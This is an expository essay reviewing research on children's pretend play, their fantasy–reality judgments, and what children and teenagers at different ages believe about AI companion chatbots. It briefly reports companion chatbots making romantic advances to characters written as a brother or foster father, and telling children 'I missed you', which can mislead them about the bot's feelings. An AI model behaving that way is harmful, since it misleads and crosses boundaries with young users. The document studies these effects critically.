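Chatbot use most resembles pretend play when young people do a great deal of imagining, as some do. Blake and colleagues studied the official Character.AI community on Discord, a chat platform, where 4,172 members had posted introductions. Of the 2,110 who gave an age under 18, 59% said they had created at least one character. A 14-year-old who loves theatre had written "an unhinged group of travelling actors". Another teenager developed a three-book plot about a half-blood cursed spirit. Many used one "character" to represent a whole cast, wrote dialogue and narration themselves, and moved on to new characters when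 they took up a new show. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) reports that adults and teenagers on Reddit describe similar uses, such as getting past writer's block or giving a favourite story a different ending.

Young users also rehearse relationships in some of this play, and Gleason thinks such rehearsal is what makes imaginary companions valuable. One 14-year-old created three "fake friends" who leave the user out. A child could act out the same scene with dolls, for much the same reasons.

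A chatbot adds lines the user didn't write, which isn't necessarily a drawback. Another child in a game of pirates does the same and usually improves the game. But another child also gets bored, objects to the plot and wants a turn as captain, while a chatbot mostly goes along with what the user wants.

These users were unusually keen, since they had joined a forum about the app, and their ages are self-reported. The account of how they play rests on only 148 posts. These young users also complain of losing control of their characters. Chatbots forgot key plot points, and a character in a wheelchair kept walking. A 13-year-old protested that all the characters kept getting jealous, regardless of their descriptions. Others had written a character as a brother or foster father, and it made romantic advances. An imaginary companion can also be jealous or rude, but the person who invented it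 doesn't have to ask a developer to change its behavior.

### What would have to be true for the analogy to hold

The good record of imaginary friends would apply to an AI companion only if other conditions were met besides the child knowing that it is pretend. She would have to write the character and keep doing a good share of the imagining as the story developed. She would have to be able to change or drop it whenever she liked, without the character pleading with her, and no company could take it away or alter it against her wishes. Her secrets would have to stay with her, and nobody could earn more by keeping her in the conversation longer.

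No study has tested which of these conditions matter most. Authorship and an easy exit seem most likely to, because they let a child with an imaginary friend decide what happens and when it ends. The teenager directing a troupe of travelling actors has much of both, at least until the model departs from the script. A ten-year-old who picks a ready-made best friend from a menu and confides in it every night may have neither, even if she would say it is only pretend.

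## How children learn to tell fiction from reality

A child who calls her AI companion "only pretend" is using a distinction she first learned from toys, games and stories. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children did not grasp it firmly until about age 12. Later experiments found that parts of it are in place by age 3, according to a review by Woolley and Ghossainy (2013), *Revisiting the Fantasy–Reality Distinction*. Other parts develop later, so a child can be good at one part of the distinction and poor at another.

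| Skill | Example | Roughly reliable by |
|---|---|---|
| Separating pretence from reality in play | Cotton wool is only pretend milk | 3 |
| Judging whether a character exists | There are no witches | 5, but later for Santa Claus |
| Keeping fictional worlds apart | Batman doesn't believe in SpongeBob | 4 to 6 |
| Judging whether something on a screen is real | The news shows real events | 7 to 9 |

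These ages are approximate, because the results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Most of the children also lived in Western countries.

### Pretend milk and an imagined monster

Children understand their own pretending very early. *Is it real?* (Bunce and Harris, 2014) describes a 1994 experiment in which two- and three-year-olds agreed that cotton wool standing in for milk was "pretend" milk, not "real" milk. *Do monsters dream?* (Sharon and Woolley, 2004) reports that young children can also stop a game when interrupted and then resume it.

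But children don't always act on this knowledge. In 1991, Paul Harris and colleagues showed four- and six-year-olds an empty box and asked them to pretend there was a creature inside, in one case a monster that liked to bite children's fingers. According to Taylor and colleagues, the children were then apprehensive about what was in the box. Harris's team suggested that children may become less sure that something is imaginary when it is frightening and seems to be in the room with them.

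The children may instead have known that the box was empty and felt nervous anyway, as adults do at horror films. Harris himself argued in 2002 that strong emotion is not convincing evidence of confusion, according to Severson and Carlson. A later Japanese study by Tomita, Kosaka and colleagues (2003), *The Influences of the Situational Actuality, Recognition of Real Existence*, supports this reading. The researchers asked children to imagine a monster in one of two empty boxes, questioned them about it, and then left each child alone with the boxes. The children's answers were related to whether they thought the monster was real, but their behavior when alone was related to how they felt. If the same is true with chatbots, a child's answer to "Is it real?" may not reveal much about how she behaves when she is alone with one.

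The box study is an imperfect guide to companions of any kind. Taylor and colleagues point out that an adult supplied the monster and meant it to be scary, whereas children invent their own imaginary companions and usually like them. An AI companion falls in between, since other people supply it but the child likes it.

### Deciding who exists

Between the ages of 3 and 5, children get much better at recognizing that imaginary creatures aren't real. Bunce and Harris cite a 2008 study in which nearly two-thirds of three-year-olds said that creatures such as monsters and witches existed, compared with only 6% of five-year-olds.

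Young children also doubt things that are real. Sharon and Woolley asked 61 preschoolers to sort pictures into three trays, for real things, pretend things and things they weren't sure about. Three-year-olds put knights in the "real" tray only 19% of the time, and four-year-olds put dinosaurs there only 29% of the time. Even five-year-olds put knights there only 59% of the time and dinosaurs 64%. Woolley and Ghossainy think preschoolers doubt as readily as they believe because they rely too much on what they have come across. In one experiment, a child rejected the galah, a real Australian cockatoo, because he had never heard of it.

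It is also hard to know what a child means by "real". Bunce and Harris showed 60 children photographs of television characters, such as the cartoon Bob the Builder, and of people dressed up as them. For each picture, they asked both "Is this the real Bob the Builder?" and "Does this Bob the Builder live in the real world?" The correct answers are opposites, because the cartoon is the genuine Bob but only the man in the costume lives in the real world. The table shows how many people in each group got at least seven of the eight answers right.

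| | Is this the real one? | Does this one live in the real world? |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | 67% | 15% |
| Five-year-olds | 60% | 45% |
| Adults | 70% | 95% |

The children's most common mistake on the second question was to say that the cartoon lived in the real world and the man in the costume didn't. Those would have been the right answers to the first question, so a four-year-old who calls Bob "real" may only mean that he isn't an impostor. "Live in the real world" is an odd phrase for a small child, so these scores probably understate what the children knew.

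The same problem arises with a chatbot. When a father asks whether Luna is real, his daughter might think he is asking whether the app exists, whether this is the genuine Luna and not a copy, or whether Luna has feelings. She could reasonably say yes to either of the first two questions, and her father might think she means that Luna has feelings.

### Santa Claus

Many children who no longer believe in witches still believe in Santa Claus. In a 2011 study that Bunce and Harris cite, 83% of children aged 3 to 7 judged Santa to be real, compared with 52% for fairies and 22% for witches. These children could reject some imaginary characters, so a general inability to tell fantasy from reality doesn't explain their belief in Santa.

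In *The child's pantheon*, Kapitány, Nelson and colleagues (2020) asked 176 Australian children aged 2 to 11 how real 13 figures were. In the first group of 95 children, whose own parents asked the questions, the ratings for Santa, the Easter Bunny and the Tooth Fairy clustered together, separately from those for SpongeBob and Princess Elsa. Older children rated fictional characters as less real than younger children did, but age made little difference to the ratings for the Santa cluster. Some older children may have been hiding their disbelief from their parents. The researchers also suspect that belief in Santa drops sharply around age 7 or 8. Their analysis would have missed such a drop because it fitted a straight line and the sample included few children that old.

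Adults tell children that Santa is real, and they back this up by leaving presents and putting out milk and cookies for him. A child who believes in him is reasoning fairly well from what the adults around her say and do. Adults also give some credence to imaginary figures. On a scale from 0 to 8, adults in the Australian study rated the realness of ghosts at 2.26 on average, though they rated nearly all the other imaginary figures close to zero. This fits Woolley's (1997) argument in *Thinking About Fantasy* that children do not think about fantasy in a fundamentally different way from adults.

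### What is on the screen

Television is harder for children to judge because real and invented events appear on the same screen. In 1994, Wright and colleagues showed different kinds of programme to five- and seven-year-olds and asked whether the events happened in real life or only on television. The five-year-olds tended to say that everything happened only on television, and couldn't tell whether the news was real. The seven-year-olds were better at recognising that some programmes are factual. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues wrote in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020) that children are still developing this ability at eight and nine.

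Children have similar doubts about books. Woolley and Cox (2007) read realistic, fantastical and religious stories to preschoolers, and fewer than 10% of the five-year-olds thought the events in the realistic or fantastical stories had really happened. Older children can also be too sceptical. A ten-year-old asked why the makers of the 2005 documentary *March of the Penguins* had used special effects if they wanted it to look so real.

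Some studies find that children lean towards doubt, but Martarelli and Mast (2013) found that children aged 3 to 8 were biased towards calling things real. The results may conflict because individual children differ. When Tullos and Woolley asked children to guess whether unfamiliar animals existed, some nearly always guessed "pretend" and others "real".

A five-year-old who thinks that nothing on television is real will correctly say that cartoons aren't real, even though she can't tell them from the news. She might also say that a chatbot isn't real just because it is on a tablet. That answer wouldn't show that she understands what a chatbot is, since she might say the same about a documentary.

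### What Batman thinks of SpongeBob

Adults place fictional characters in separate imaginary worlds. In 2006, Deena Skolnick and Paul Bloom tested whether children do the same by asking 24 children aged 4 to 6 and 24 adults what characters believed about each other. According to Scientific American, most children said that Batman isn't real, that Batman thinks his partner Robin is real, and that Batman doesn't think the cartoon fish Nemo is real. These answers closely matched the adults'. Futility Closet's *Fancy That* (2024) reports that in a second study, children accepted that characters from the same world can act on each other.

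The children were, however, more likely than adults to say mistakenly that Batman thinks Robin is make-believe, according to Comics Beat's *Children think Batman thinks Robin doesn't exist*. They may have answered from their own point of view rather than Batman's.

Children as young as three also keep their own games separate. Skolnick Weisberg and Bloom (2009) played two pretend games in a row with children. When the researcher said she was bored and wanted to play something else, the children rarely carried pretend objects over into the next game. They carried them over much more often when she had only suggested taking a break, according to The Psychologist.

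A chatbot can blur the boundary, assumed in these studies, between a fictional character's world and the child's own. Batman can't respond to a child watching his show, but a chatbot playing him can greet her by name and ask about her spelling test. Knowing that Batman and SpongeBob live in different worlds doesn't help her much when Batman seems to know about her world.

### When a chatbot says "I missed you"

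Children decide what is real partly from four cues: whether they made the thing up, what trusted adults say about it, whether it breaks the rules of the world as they know them, and whether other people treat it as real. Suppose the ten-year-old with Luna opens the app after a weekend away and reads "I missed you". She already knows that Luna is an app, but the four cues give her little help in deciding whether Luna missed her.

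**Did I make it up?** Children with imaginary companions often explain that they invented the friend, and knowing this is probably their best cue that the friend is pretend. The girl did not write Luna's "I missed you", so she lacks this cue. Severson and Carlson make a similar point about robots, whose personalities come ready-made, like Batman's and Cinderella's. They add that a child who built or controlled a robot might treat it more like a toy she had brought to life herself. But even if the girl had written Luna's personality, the greeting would still surprise her, as a friend's would.

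Children learn from adults about real things they can't see, such as germs, but adults can also persuade them of things that aren't true. In a 2004 experiment by Woolley, Boerger and Markman, researchers visited a preschool before Halloween and told children about the Candy Witch, who swaps sweets for toys. Some children's parents then made the swap overnight. About two-thirds of the children said that she was real, and the older ones believed more firmly if she had "visited" them. Corriveau, Chen and Harris (2015) found that children with a secular upbringing were more likely than religious children to judge that the heroes of magical stories were fictional.

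Children don't always believe what they are told. When the anthropologist Margaret Mead visited the island of Manus, adults there told boys that each had a guardian ghost, and the boys showed little interest. With a chatbot, adults may never tell a child whether it has feelings. A parent who says "Ask ChatGPT" correctly implies that ChatGPT exists and can answer questions. But if a companion chatbot called Luna says it missed her, Luna may be the child's only source on whether that is true, and a chatbot that has been right about fractions may seem trustworthy.

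Children use impossible events in a story to judge whether it could happen. *What Can Really Happen* reports that religious and secular children appeal to causal rules about equally often, though they accept different kinds of cause. Young children apply such rules too strictly. Shtulman and Carey (2007) asked children whether unlikely but possible events, such as a person drinking onion juice, could happen in real life. Four-year-olds answered correctly 22% of the time, compared with 50% for five-year-olds and 65% for eight-year-olds.

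When an AI companion says "I missed you", it doesn't break any rule that a child is likely to know, as a character who walks through a wall would. The child hears the same sentence from her grandmother. To see the problem with it, she would have to know something about what the program was doing while she was away, which she can't observe. The companion's unfamiliarity might have made her wary at first. In a 2011 study by Cook and Sobel, four- and six-year-olds were less likely to call a machine real if they had never met one like it, such as a machine that beeps when someone enters the room. A child who talks to an AI companion every day no longer has that reason for doubt.

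**Do other people treat it as real?** Kapitány and colleagues argue that rituals work as a kind of testimony. When a whole street puts up Christmas trees, children see people going to a lot of trouble for Santa and conclude that he must exist. The researchers contrast the Candy Witch with Princess Alice. Children had to save sweets for the Candy Witch and parents had to telephone her, while in another experiment children were told that Princess Alice was in the room but invisible. Only 11 of 23 children said they believed in Alice, and being told she was there did not change how likely children were to cheat at a game. The contrast suggests that rituals strengthen belief, but the Candy Witch also left a toy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the ritual from the effect of the toy as evidence.

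People also behave socially towards chatbots. The girl's friends may compare what their characters said last night, and her brother may say goodnight to his. The chatbots do reply, but to her it may look as though her friends and brother are talking to someone who could miss them.

The companion's own behaviour can add to the impression. In an experiment by Eugene Subbotsky, most of the children who doubted that a "magic" table could bring toy animals to life believed it after the experimenter made the animals move with a hidden magnet. If Luna asks, "How was your swimming lesson?", the app is drawing on a stored conversation, but a child could easily take the question as proof that Luna had been thinking about her.

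Carrick and Quas (2006) found that children tended to judge happy and neutral pictures as real even when they showed something fantastical, and to judge frightening or angry ones as unreal even when they were realistic. Nobody has shown that this applies to what a chatbot says, but if it does, a child would doubt a threat from an AI companion more readily than a kind word.

### Why skill with fiction may not carry over

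Most of these experiments test whether children can tell if something exists or if an event could happen. An AI companion does exist, so a child has to work out which of its apparent qualities it really has. What she has learned about witches or Batman doesn't settle that, so she could do well on every fiction test and still believe that Luna missed her.

A child's skill at telling fiction from reality may even mislead her about Luna, her AI companion. If she thinks of Luna as a cartoon character, she will know that Luna is not a person, but she may also wrongly assume that nothing she tells Luna leaves the game. She may wrongly believe that Luna's feelings are real if she puts Luna in the same category as real things, though she will then understand that the conversation has consequences.

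Sharon and Woolley asked children whether Santa, a monster or a fairy was real, and also asked 12 yes-or-no questions about each one's body, biology, social life and mind. They concluded that preschoolers understand the boundary between fantasy and reality better than people often suppose. Questions like these would suit chatbots better than asking only whether they are real. A parent could ask a child whether Luna sleeps, whether she can be lonely and who decides what she says.

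Studies of other machines suggest that children will see chatbots as lifelike in some ways but not in others. *Minds of Machines* reports that children aged 4 to 11 attribute feelings to voice assistants and robot vacuum cleaners, and van Straten and colleagues note that children can believe both that a robot has a mind and that people built and control it. The age at which a child stops believing in monsters is therefore a poor guide to when she will understand that a chatbot saying "I missed you" is not evidence that it missed her.

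## What children and teenagers believe about chatbots at each age

Several research teams have asked children about talking machines, but hardly any covered all three parts of awareness. Most asked whether the machine could think or feel, or whether the child would rather ask the machine or a person a question. Some used robots or voice assistants such as Alexa, which could not hold a conversation the way current chatbots can.

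The table gives a rough reading of the evidence, which is shakiest for the youngest children and for the last column.

| | It is a machine | It lacks a person's feelings for the user | A company controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preschool (3–6) | Hardly tested | Many credit it with feelings | Hardly tested |
| Middle childhood (7–11) | Most seem to know | Answers depend on the question | Some know that people program it |
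| Adolescence (12–17) | Nearly all seem to know | Most seem to know, but some waver | Patchy |

### Preschool children

The most detailed study of preschoolers with a modern chatbot is *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025), from Pilyoung Kim's laboratory at the University of Denver. In it, 23 children aged 5 and 6 made up stories with Fluffo, a cartoon red panda that ran on GPT-4. Each child told one story with Fluffo, one with a parent and one with both. A researcher checked everything Fluffo was about to say. Only two of the children had used an AI chatbot before, though 21 had used a smart speaker.

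Afterwards, an interviewer asked each child 25 yes-or-no questions about Fluffo and the same questions about the parent. The questions covered five areas, with five questions in each, so answering yes to every question in an area produced a score of 5.

| Average score out of 5 | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Senses, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Feelings, such as happiness and sadness | 3.57 | 4.86 |
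| Imagination, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowledge, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

The fifth area covered wants and preferences. The researchers dropped it because more than half of the children had missing answers. That is a pity, because whether a companion misses a child depends partly on what it wants.

Some of the yeses were reasonable. Fluffo did hear the children, in the sense that software turned their speech into text and the chatbot replied to it. The score for feelings is more worrying, but the children varied a lot, and at least one said no to all five questions about feelings.

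It is hard to be sure what the children meant. The researchers had introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains, so a child who said that Fluffo can be sad may have been talking about the panda in the story. The four-year-olds who told Marjorie Taylor's team that they could see their imaginary companions were answering as part of a game, and these children may have been too. The study also didn't compare Fluffo with a stuffed panda or a simpler machine, so we can't tell how often children would have said yes about any friendly character.

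The children wore caps that measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. The researchers focused on the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in working out what someone else is thinking. Among the 18 children with usable recordings, those who thought Fluffo had more senses tended to have more activity on the right side of this region when they were alone with Fluffo (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match). When a parent joined in, the pattern reversed, with a correlation of −0.66.

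Kim and colleagues suggest that a child who thinks Fluffo can see and hear tries harder to guess what it has in mind, and that a parent takes over some of that work. But the session with both Fluffo and a parent always came last, so the children may have got used to Fluffo by then. A brain recording also can't distinguish belief from play, since anyone making up a story with a panda has to think about what the panda is thinking.

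Children with more activity in this region when alone with Fluffo also said they felt more scared at the end. The analysis was exploratory, and very few children were scared at all, with an average rating of 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4. Of the 19 children who named a favourite session, 15 chose one with Fluffo (eight alone with Fluffo and seven with a parent there too), and four chose the session with only the parent.

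Studies of older technology also find that young children see minds in machines. *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes two. Flanagan and colleagues surveyed about 130 children aged 4 to 11, who credited Alexa with more human-like thoughts and emotions than a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The difference suggests that children respond to what a machine does rather than saying yes to everything. Dietz and colleagues compared adults with children aged 3 to 8 and found that the children did not consistently distinguish human minds from those of conversational AI.

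Preschoolers are also willing to learn from machines. Four- to six-year-olds preferred asking a voice assistant about science to asking another child, according to *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*. They trusted even its circular explanations. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) let 30 children aged 5 and 6 ask either an Amazon Echo or a human about obscure animals. They preferred to ask the Echo, but when it and the human disagreed, the children favored neither answer.

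PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes an experiment in which children tended to choose a robot over a human to share secrets with and to be friends with, especially when the robot had been the more reliable source. Older children leaned more towards the human. The result may not apply to chatbots, which lack a robot's body and face.

These findings are mainly about the second part of awareness. Kim's 25 questions did not cover who had made Fluffo or who decided what it could say. Five-year-olds probably have only a vague idea of what a company is, but that is a guess. Even on feelings, the evidence from modern chatbots comes largely from 23 white American children, mostly from well-educated families, who interacted with a single chatbot, a cartoon panda.

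### Middle childhood

Girouard and Gelman write in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026) that by age 7, children who want a fact say they would rather ask a smart device than someone they know, even a parent or teacher. A Swedish experiment tested this preference with a current chatbot and the child's parent.

In 2025, Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University asked 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds to choose whether a parent or ChatGPT should answer each of 21 questions they heard, as described in SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026). The parent waited in a nearby room, where the child could reach them by phone, and ChatGPT spoke aloud from an iPad. Seven questions were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word, and seven were about other people's behaviour, such as what it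 means when someone keeps looking at you without speaking.

The researchers scored each set from −7, for a child who always chose the parent, to +7, for one who always chose ChatGPT. The average scores are as follows.

| Questions put to ChatGPT, out of 7 | Age 6 | Age 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Other people's behaviour | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The surprising result is in the middle row, where the children chose ChatGPT for questions about understanding people at least as often as for questions about facts. The small difference between the two could be chance.

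Several things may have made the children more likely to choose ChatGPT. Each child had just chatted with it for about five minutes, and it had been told her name and interests. Talking to it may also have been a novelty. Nobody asked the children why they chose as they did, so their choices may reflect curiosity about what ChatGPT would say more than trust in it.

Of the children, 82% said that ChatGPT could make mistakes, including 94% of the eight-year-olds and, by implication, about 70% of the six-year-olds. Yet only one eight-year-old in 35 said that a parent knew more than the AI, while the six-year-olds were evenly split on that question. The older children were more aware that it could be wrong and also more impressed by it. These views are compatible, since an encyclopaedia can contain errors and still cover more than a parent knows.

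When asked whether the AI could make mistakes, one six-year-old replied, "Yes, he just lied." The child had noticed an error but explained it as a deliberate act, as if the AI were a person. Telling the child that chatbots make mistakes would not correct that explanation.

Another child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." Comparing how well each knows the child is a sensible way to tell a parent from a machine, and the eight-year-olds relied on it more than the six-year-olds did. It works less well for an AI companion that stores past conversations, because after a few months the companion may be able to bring up a quarrel at school that the child never mentioned to her mother.

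The experiment measured whom children consult, which is only indirectly related to whether they think a chatbot has feelings. A child might ask ChatGPT why a classmate is staring at her and still think of it as a very good search engine.

#### How they think it works

Dangol and colleagues studied what American children think goes on inside an AI. They used puzzles made of coloured grids, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. After a design session with eight children, they ran a larger study with 106 children in grades 3 to 8, who are mostly between 8 and 14. The children's explanations of how AI reasons fell into three groups:

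- **Inherent:** AI is clever because it is technology.
- **Deductive:** AI applies rules that it already has.
- **Inductive:** AI finds patterns in examples and uses them to make predictions.

Children in grades 3 to 5 often gave the inherent explanation. It became less common with each grade and had disappeared by grade 7, when most children described AI as finding patterns.

These explanations affect what a child can work out about a companion. A nine-year-old who thinks computers are naturally clever knows that Luna is a machine, but has no particular reason to doubt it when it says "I missed you". A thirteen-year-old who knows that chatbots learn patterns from human writing can see that Luna would say this whether or not it had missed her. Dangol's team did not ask about feelings, though, so no one knows how many thirteen-year-olds make that inference.

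The eight children in the design session expected AI to struggle with social and emotional reasoning, but the slightly younger Swedish children were happy to ask ChatGPT about other people. The eight probably knew more about AI than other children, because they belonged to a group that regularly designs technology with researchers and most of them had used AI before.

#### Whether they think it feels

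Some evidence suggests that children of this age know a chatbot has no feelings. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 to choose a doctor, another grown-up or a chatbot as a source of answers. The children recognised that a chatbot can't experience things or empathise. This is a student project, and its age range is too wide to show when children learn this. Dangol and colleagues cite research in which children aged 5 to 12 saw generative AI more as a tool for making things than as something capable of human emotions.

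However, at a workshop in Finland in summer 2025, many children aged 10 to 12 described AI as a friend and said they felt attached to it, according to preliminary findings from the University of Oulu. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, reports that some children see chatbots as human-like and call them "he" or "she". It also reports that two in five children who use chatbots, and half of the more vulnerable users, have no concerns about following the chatbots' advice.

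These findings may be compatible. A child who uses AI to make pictures will think of it as a tool, and one who chats with it after school may call it a friend. Neither word shows whether the child thinks the AI feels anything for her. Pronouns are even weaker evidence, since adults also tend to call a chatbot "she" when it has a woman's voice and name. Studies could settle this by asking children who use companions whether the companion is sad when they log off, and why they think so.

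The best evidence on what children understand about the company behind a chatbot is still the Common Sense Media survey, in which many children held AI itself responsible for what it says. A child can know that people program a chatbot without realising that someone could change its personality next week.

### Adolescence

Much of the recent evidence on teenagers comes from what they write to one another. In *AI Is Turning Too Human*, Zhu (2026) collected posts about AI written between January 2023 and July 2026 on the Reddit forum r/teenagers. Researchers used language models to help find eight themes in a sample of the posts, reviewed the themes, and then had a language model sort 11,083 posts into them. The largest theme, with 37% of posts, was everyday and social use, such as asking for advice or sharing something funny. Two smaller themes were companionship and personification, Zhu's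 term for discussing AI as if it had feelings or intentions.

In the posts about personification, teenagers notice the illusion and argue about it. One wrote that ChatGPT "got mad at me" and asked, "Are they gaining consciousness?" This teenager might be worried or joking, and Zhu warns against taking such posts as literal belief that AI is sentient. Another, who clearly knows ChatGPT isn't a person, was annoyed that it had replied "Same" and asked why it was "saying Same like it's a person bro".

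In the companionship posts, the writers often acknowledge that the companion is artificial. One teenager, who kept personal experiences from other people but told them to AI, asked, "Why does a robot understand me more than my friends and family?" This teenager knows the companion is a robot but still seems to believe that it understands them.

The odds that a post about AI was about personification fell by 25% a year, and the odds that it was about companionship fell by 13% a year. The odds that it was about whether something online was real or AI-generated rose by 46% a year. Teenagers may be finding it less remarkable that a machine talks like a person. But posts about AI grew from 0.43% of all posts in 2023–2025 to 1.08% in the first seven months of 2026, so the number of teenagers with companions could have risen while their share of the discussion fell.

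Posts on r/teenagers are good evidence of the range of things teenagers think about chatbots, but they don't reliably show how common each view is. People choose what to post, and an odd reply from ChatGPT makes a better post than an ordinary one. Nobody checks posters' ages, either.

Teenagers also seem to want different things from a chatbot than younger children do. For *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers had young people build their own chatbots and choose settings such as how confident and how transparent each one would be. Those aged 8 to 13 set confidence higher and cared more about a chatbot's social and emotional side. Those aged 14 to 18 set transparency higher and said their trust depended on the chatbot admitting its limits. The age groups worked in different environments and were taught differently, so age may not be the reason for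 these differences.

Teenagers may prefer a warm chatbot when the conversation is personal. In *I am here for you* (2025), 67% of adolescents preferred a chatbot with a relational style, and only 14% preferred one with a transparent style. Their parents also favored the relational style, but by a smaller margin, 53% to 29%. The participants knew they were choosing between two chatbots, and 94% of the adolescents had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Teenagers can therefore prefer a relational style even when they know the chatbot is a machine.

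Teenagers' understanding of who controls AI is harder to judge. Posts about personal control and safety became more common in Zhu's collection, but their typical words were "deepfake", "verification", "face" and "nudes". These teenagers worry about what others can do with their pictures and data, which is different from knowing that a company can change or remove a companion. Users of Character.AI have had to learn that from experience.

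### Dual awareness

Many of these children and teenagers know that a chatbot is a program but treat it as a social being anyway. Jayathilake and Ma (2026) call this "dual consciousness" in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, the fullest account of it across ages. They reviewed 35 studies published between 2022 and August 2025 on under-18s and chatbots that run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and sorted the young people's reactions into five types.

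| Reaction | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a relationship | 20 | Treating the chatbot as a friend, teacher or parent |
| Explaining failures in human terms | 12 | Saying that a silent chatbot is tired, hungry or dead |
| Mixing courtesy with mistreatment | 12 | Saying "please" and "thank you"; deliberately abusing it |
| Exploring social limits | 10 | Asking its age; telling it secrets |
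| Dual awareness | 8 | Knowing that people programmed it, but asking whether it is happy |

The review also finds that human-like characters, friendliness and well-judged help all contribute to children treating chatbots as human, but a chatbot doesn't have to look human. In ten studies, children responded socially to characters such as a tree, an emu and a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that coherent conversation is enough by itself. That may be right, but many of these characters also had cartoon faces or funny voices, which may have contributed, since children have long talked to cartoon animals.

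Jayathilake and Ma then matched the reactions to Piaget's stages of development, using the ages of the participants in each study. At every stage, some participants formed some kind of relationship with a chatbot, and some explained its failures in human terms, though these explanations probably differ between a four-year-old who thinks the chatbot is hungry and a teenager who calls it stupid. Some participants in middle childhood and adolescence recognised a chatbot's disclaimers, such as a reply that begins "As an AI language model", but no preschoolers in these studies did. Romantic relationships appeared only among adolescents.

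They conclude from this that dual awareness, which they call the "most protective outcome", is largely unavailable to the youngest children, who are the most inclined to think of a chatbot as alive.

#### Who was in the studies

The claims about age look much weaker beside the ages of the children whom the original researchers recruited.

| Claim about age | Studies behind it | Ages recruited |
|---|---|---|
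| Preschoolers don't recognise disclaimers | 2 | 7–13 and 9–14 |
| Only in middle childhood do children contrast AI with human creativity | 2 | 6–11 and 8–12 |
| Adolescents no longer see a chatbot as programmed yet able to think for itself | 2 | 4–7 and 7–12 |
| Romantic relationships appear only in adolescence | 1 | 13–17 |
| Deliberate abuse appears only in adolescence | 1 | 13–17 |

Neither study of disclaimers included preschoolers. Three-year-olds probably don't understand "As an AI language model", but the review has no evidence about whether they do. The studies behind the third claim included nobody over 12.

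The findings on romance and abuse come from one study by Yu and colleagues, who analysed Reddit posts and interviewed teenagers and parents. It is the only one of the 35 studies whose listed subject is character chatbots and virtual relationships. The other studies of adolescents looked at topics such as group work in class and a chatbot that taught lagoon ecology.

The review includes some evidence of dual awareness in young children, despite its conclusion. One of the eight studies tested a chatbot that read stories with 4-to-7-year-olds, and the review lists that study among those in which children saw the chatbot as both human-made and able to think for itself. A second study's participants are listed as "2–8", which may refer to school grades rather than ages, because Jayathilake and Ma also describe them as primary and middle schoolers.

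#### Belief or play

Jayathilake and Ma describe dual awareness as a willing suspension of disbelief, like that of someone enjoying a play. This fits a child who knows that a chatbot is a program and asks its favourite colour for fun, but not a child who thinks a chatbot is programmed but can still think for itself. The second child isn't suspending disbelief, because her idea of what chatbots are allows that Luna might really have missed her.

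Both children count towards the eight studies, as do children who only compared a chatbot with Google or a calculator. The eight studies therefore include both complete and partial awareness. A child can qualify by having one of the three parts of awareness, knowing that the chatbot is a machine, while being wrong about whether it has feelings.

#### Whether it protects

The claim that dual awareness protects children is a hypothesis. Jayathilake and Ma reason that a child who remembers what a chatbot is will keep a critical distance, but they report no study that compared whether children with dual awareness became more or less dependent or upset than children without it. Their review therefore can't be used as evidence for the claim.

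Such harm would have been hard to detect in these studies anyway, because most lasted only one session or a few, and most of the chatbots were for learning. Spending 40 minutes with a storytelling penguin gives a child little opportunity to develop problems such as lost sleep. The review notes these limits, and also that few studies included young children or gave detailed ages. Its strongest finding is that, across many kinds of chatbot, children who know they are talking to a program often still treat it as a social being.

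### Understanding and romance

Adolescents understand chatbots best of the three age groups, but they are also the group in which the review finds romantic relationships. This suggests that knowing what a chatbot is doesn't prevent attachment.

Some of this pattern comes from which ages researchers chose to study. Jayathilake and Ma suggest that treating a chatbot as a romantic partner requires the abstract social thinking of adolescence. In their keystroke study, Maheux and colleagues found that romantic role-play was more common among users under 12 than among those aged 16 and 17, which gives reason to doubt that suggestion. Children can type a love scene without being in love, and under-12s who use these apps are unusual. But some younger children do take part in chatbot romance, and researchers have hardly studied what they believe while doing so.

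Teenagers also differ from younger children in ways unrelated to their understanding of chatbots. They are more interested in romance and usually have more privacy and later bedtimes. Fifteen-year-olds could therefore be more attached to their companions than nine-year-olds even if understanding chatbots weakens attachment somewhat. To test whether it does, researchers would have to compare teenagers of the same age who believe different things about their companions, or change what some of them believe and measure whether their attachment changes.

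The evidence from adolescents counts against a stronger version of the assumption, that a user who knows what a companion is will not become attached at all. The review lists Yu's study of teenagers' virtual relationships as one of eight under dual awareness, because its participants compared chatbots with other technologies. Those participants may not have been the ones who had romances, but the sample was not ignorant about machines.

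Young users also often know that a chatbot is software before they form a relationship with it. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 people aged 10 to 17 in early 2026. According to Leaver (2026), in *Who's Raising Our Children*, most of those who discussed personal issues with AI had first used it for something else, such as homework or entertainment. A teenager who has spent a year correcting ChatGPT's chemistry mistakes still knows it is software when she first tells it about a break-up.

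One teenager in Zhu's collection repeatedly went to ChatGPT and Gemini for emotional support and felt "praised" and "appreciated". In the same post, the teenager concluded that "it's just artificial connection" and compared the experience to talking to a mirror. It is unclear from the post when the teenager reached that view, but someone who takes the same troubles to two competing chatbots presumably knows that they are products.

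## Why feelings persist when a person knows better

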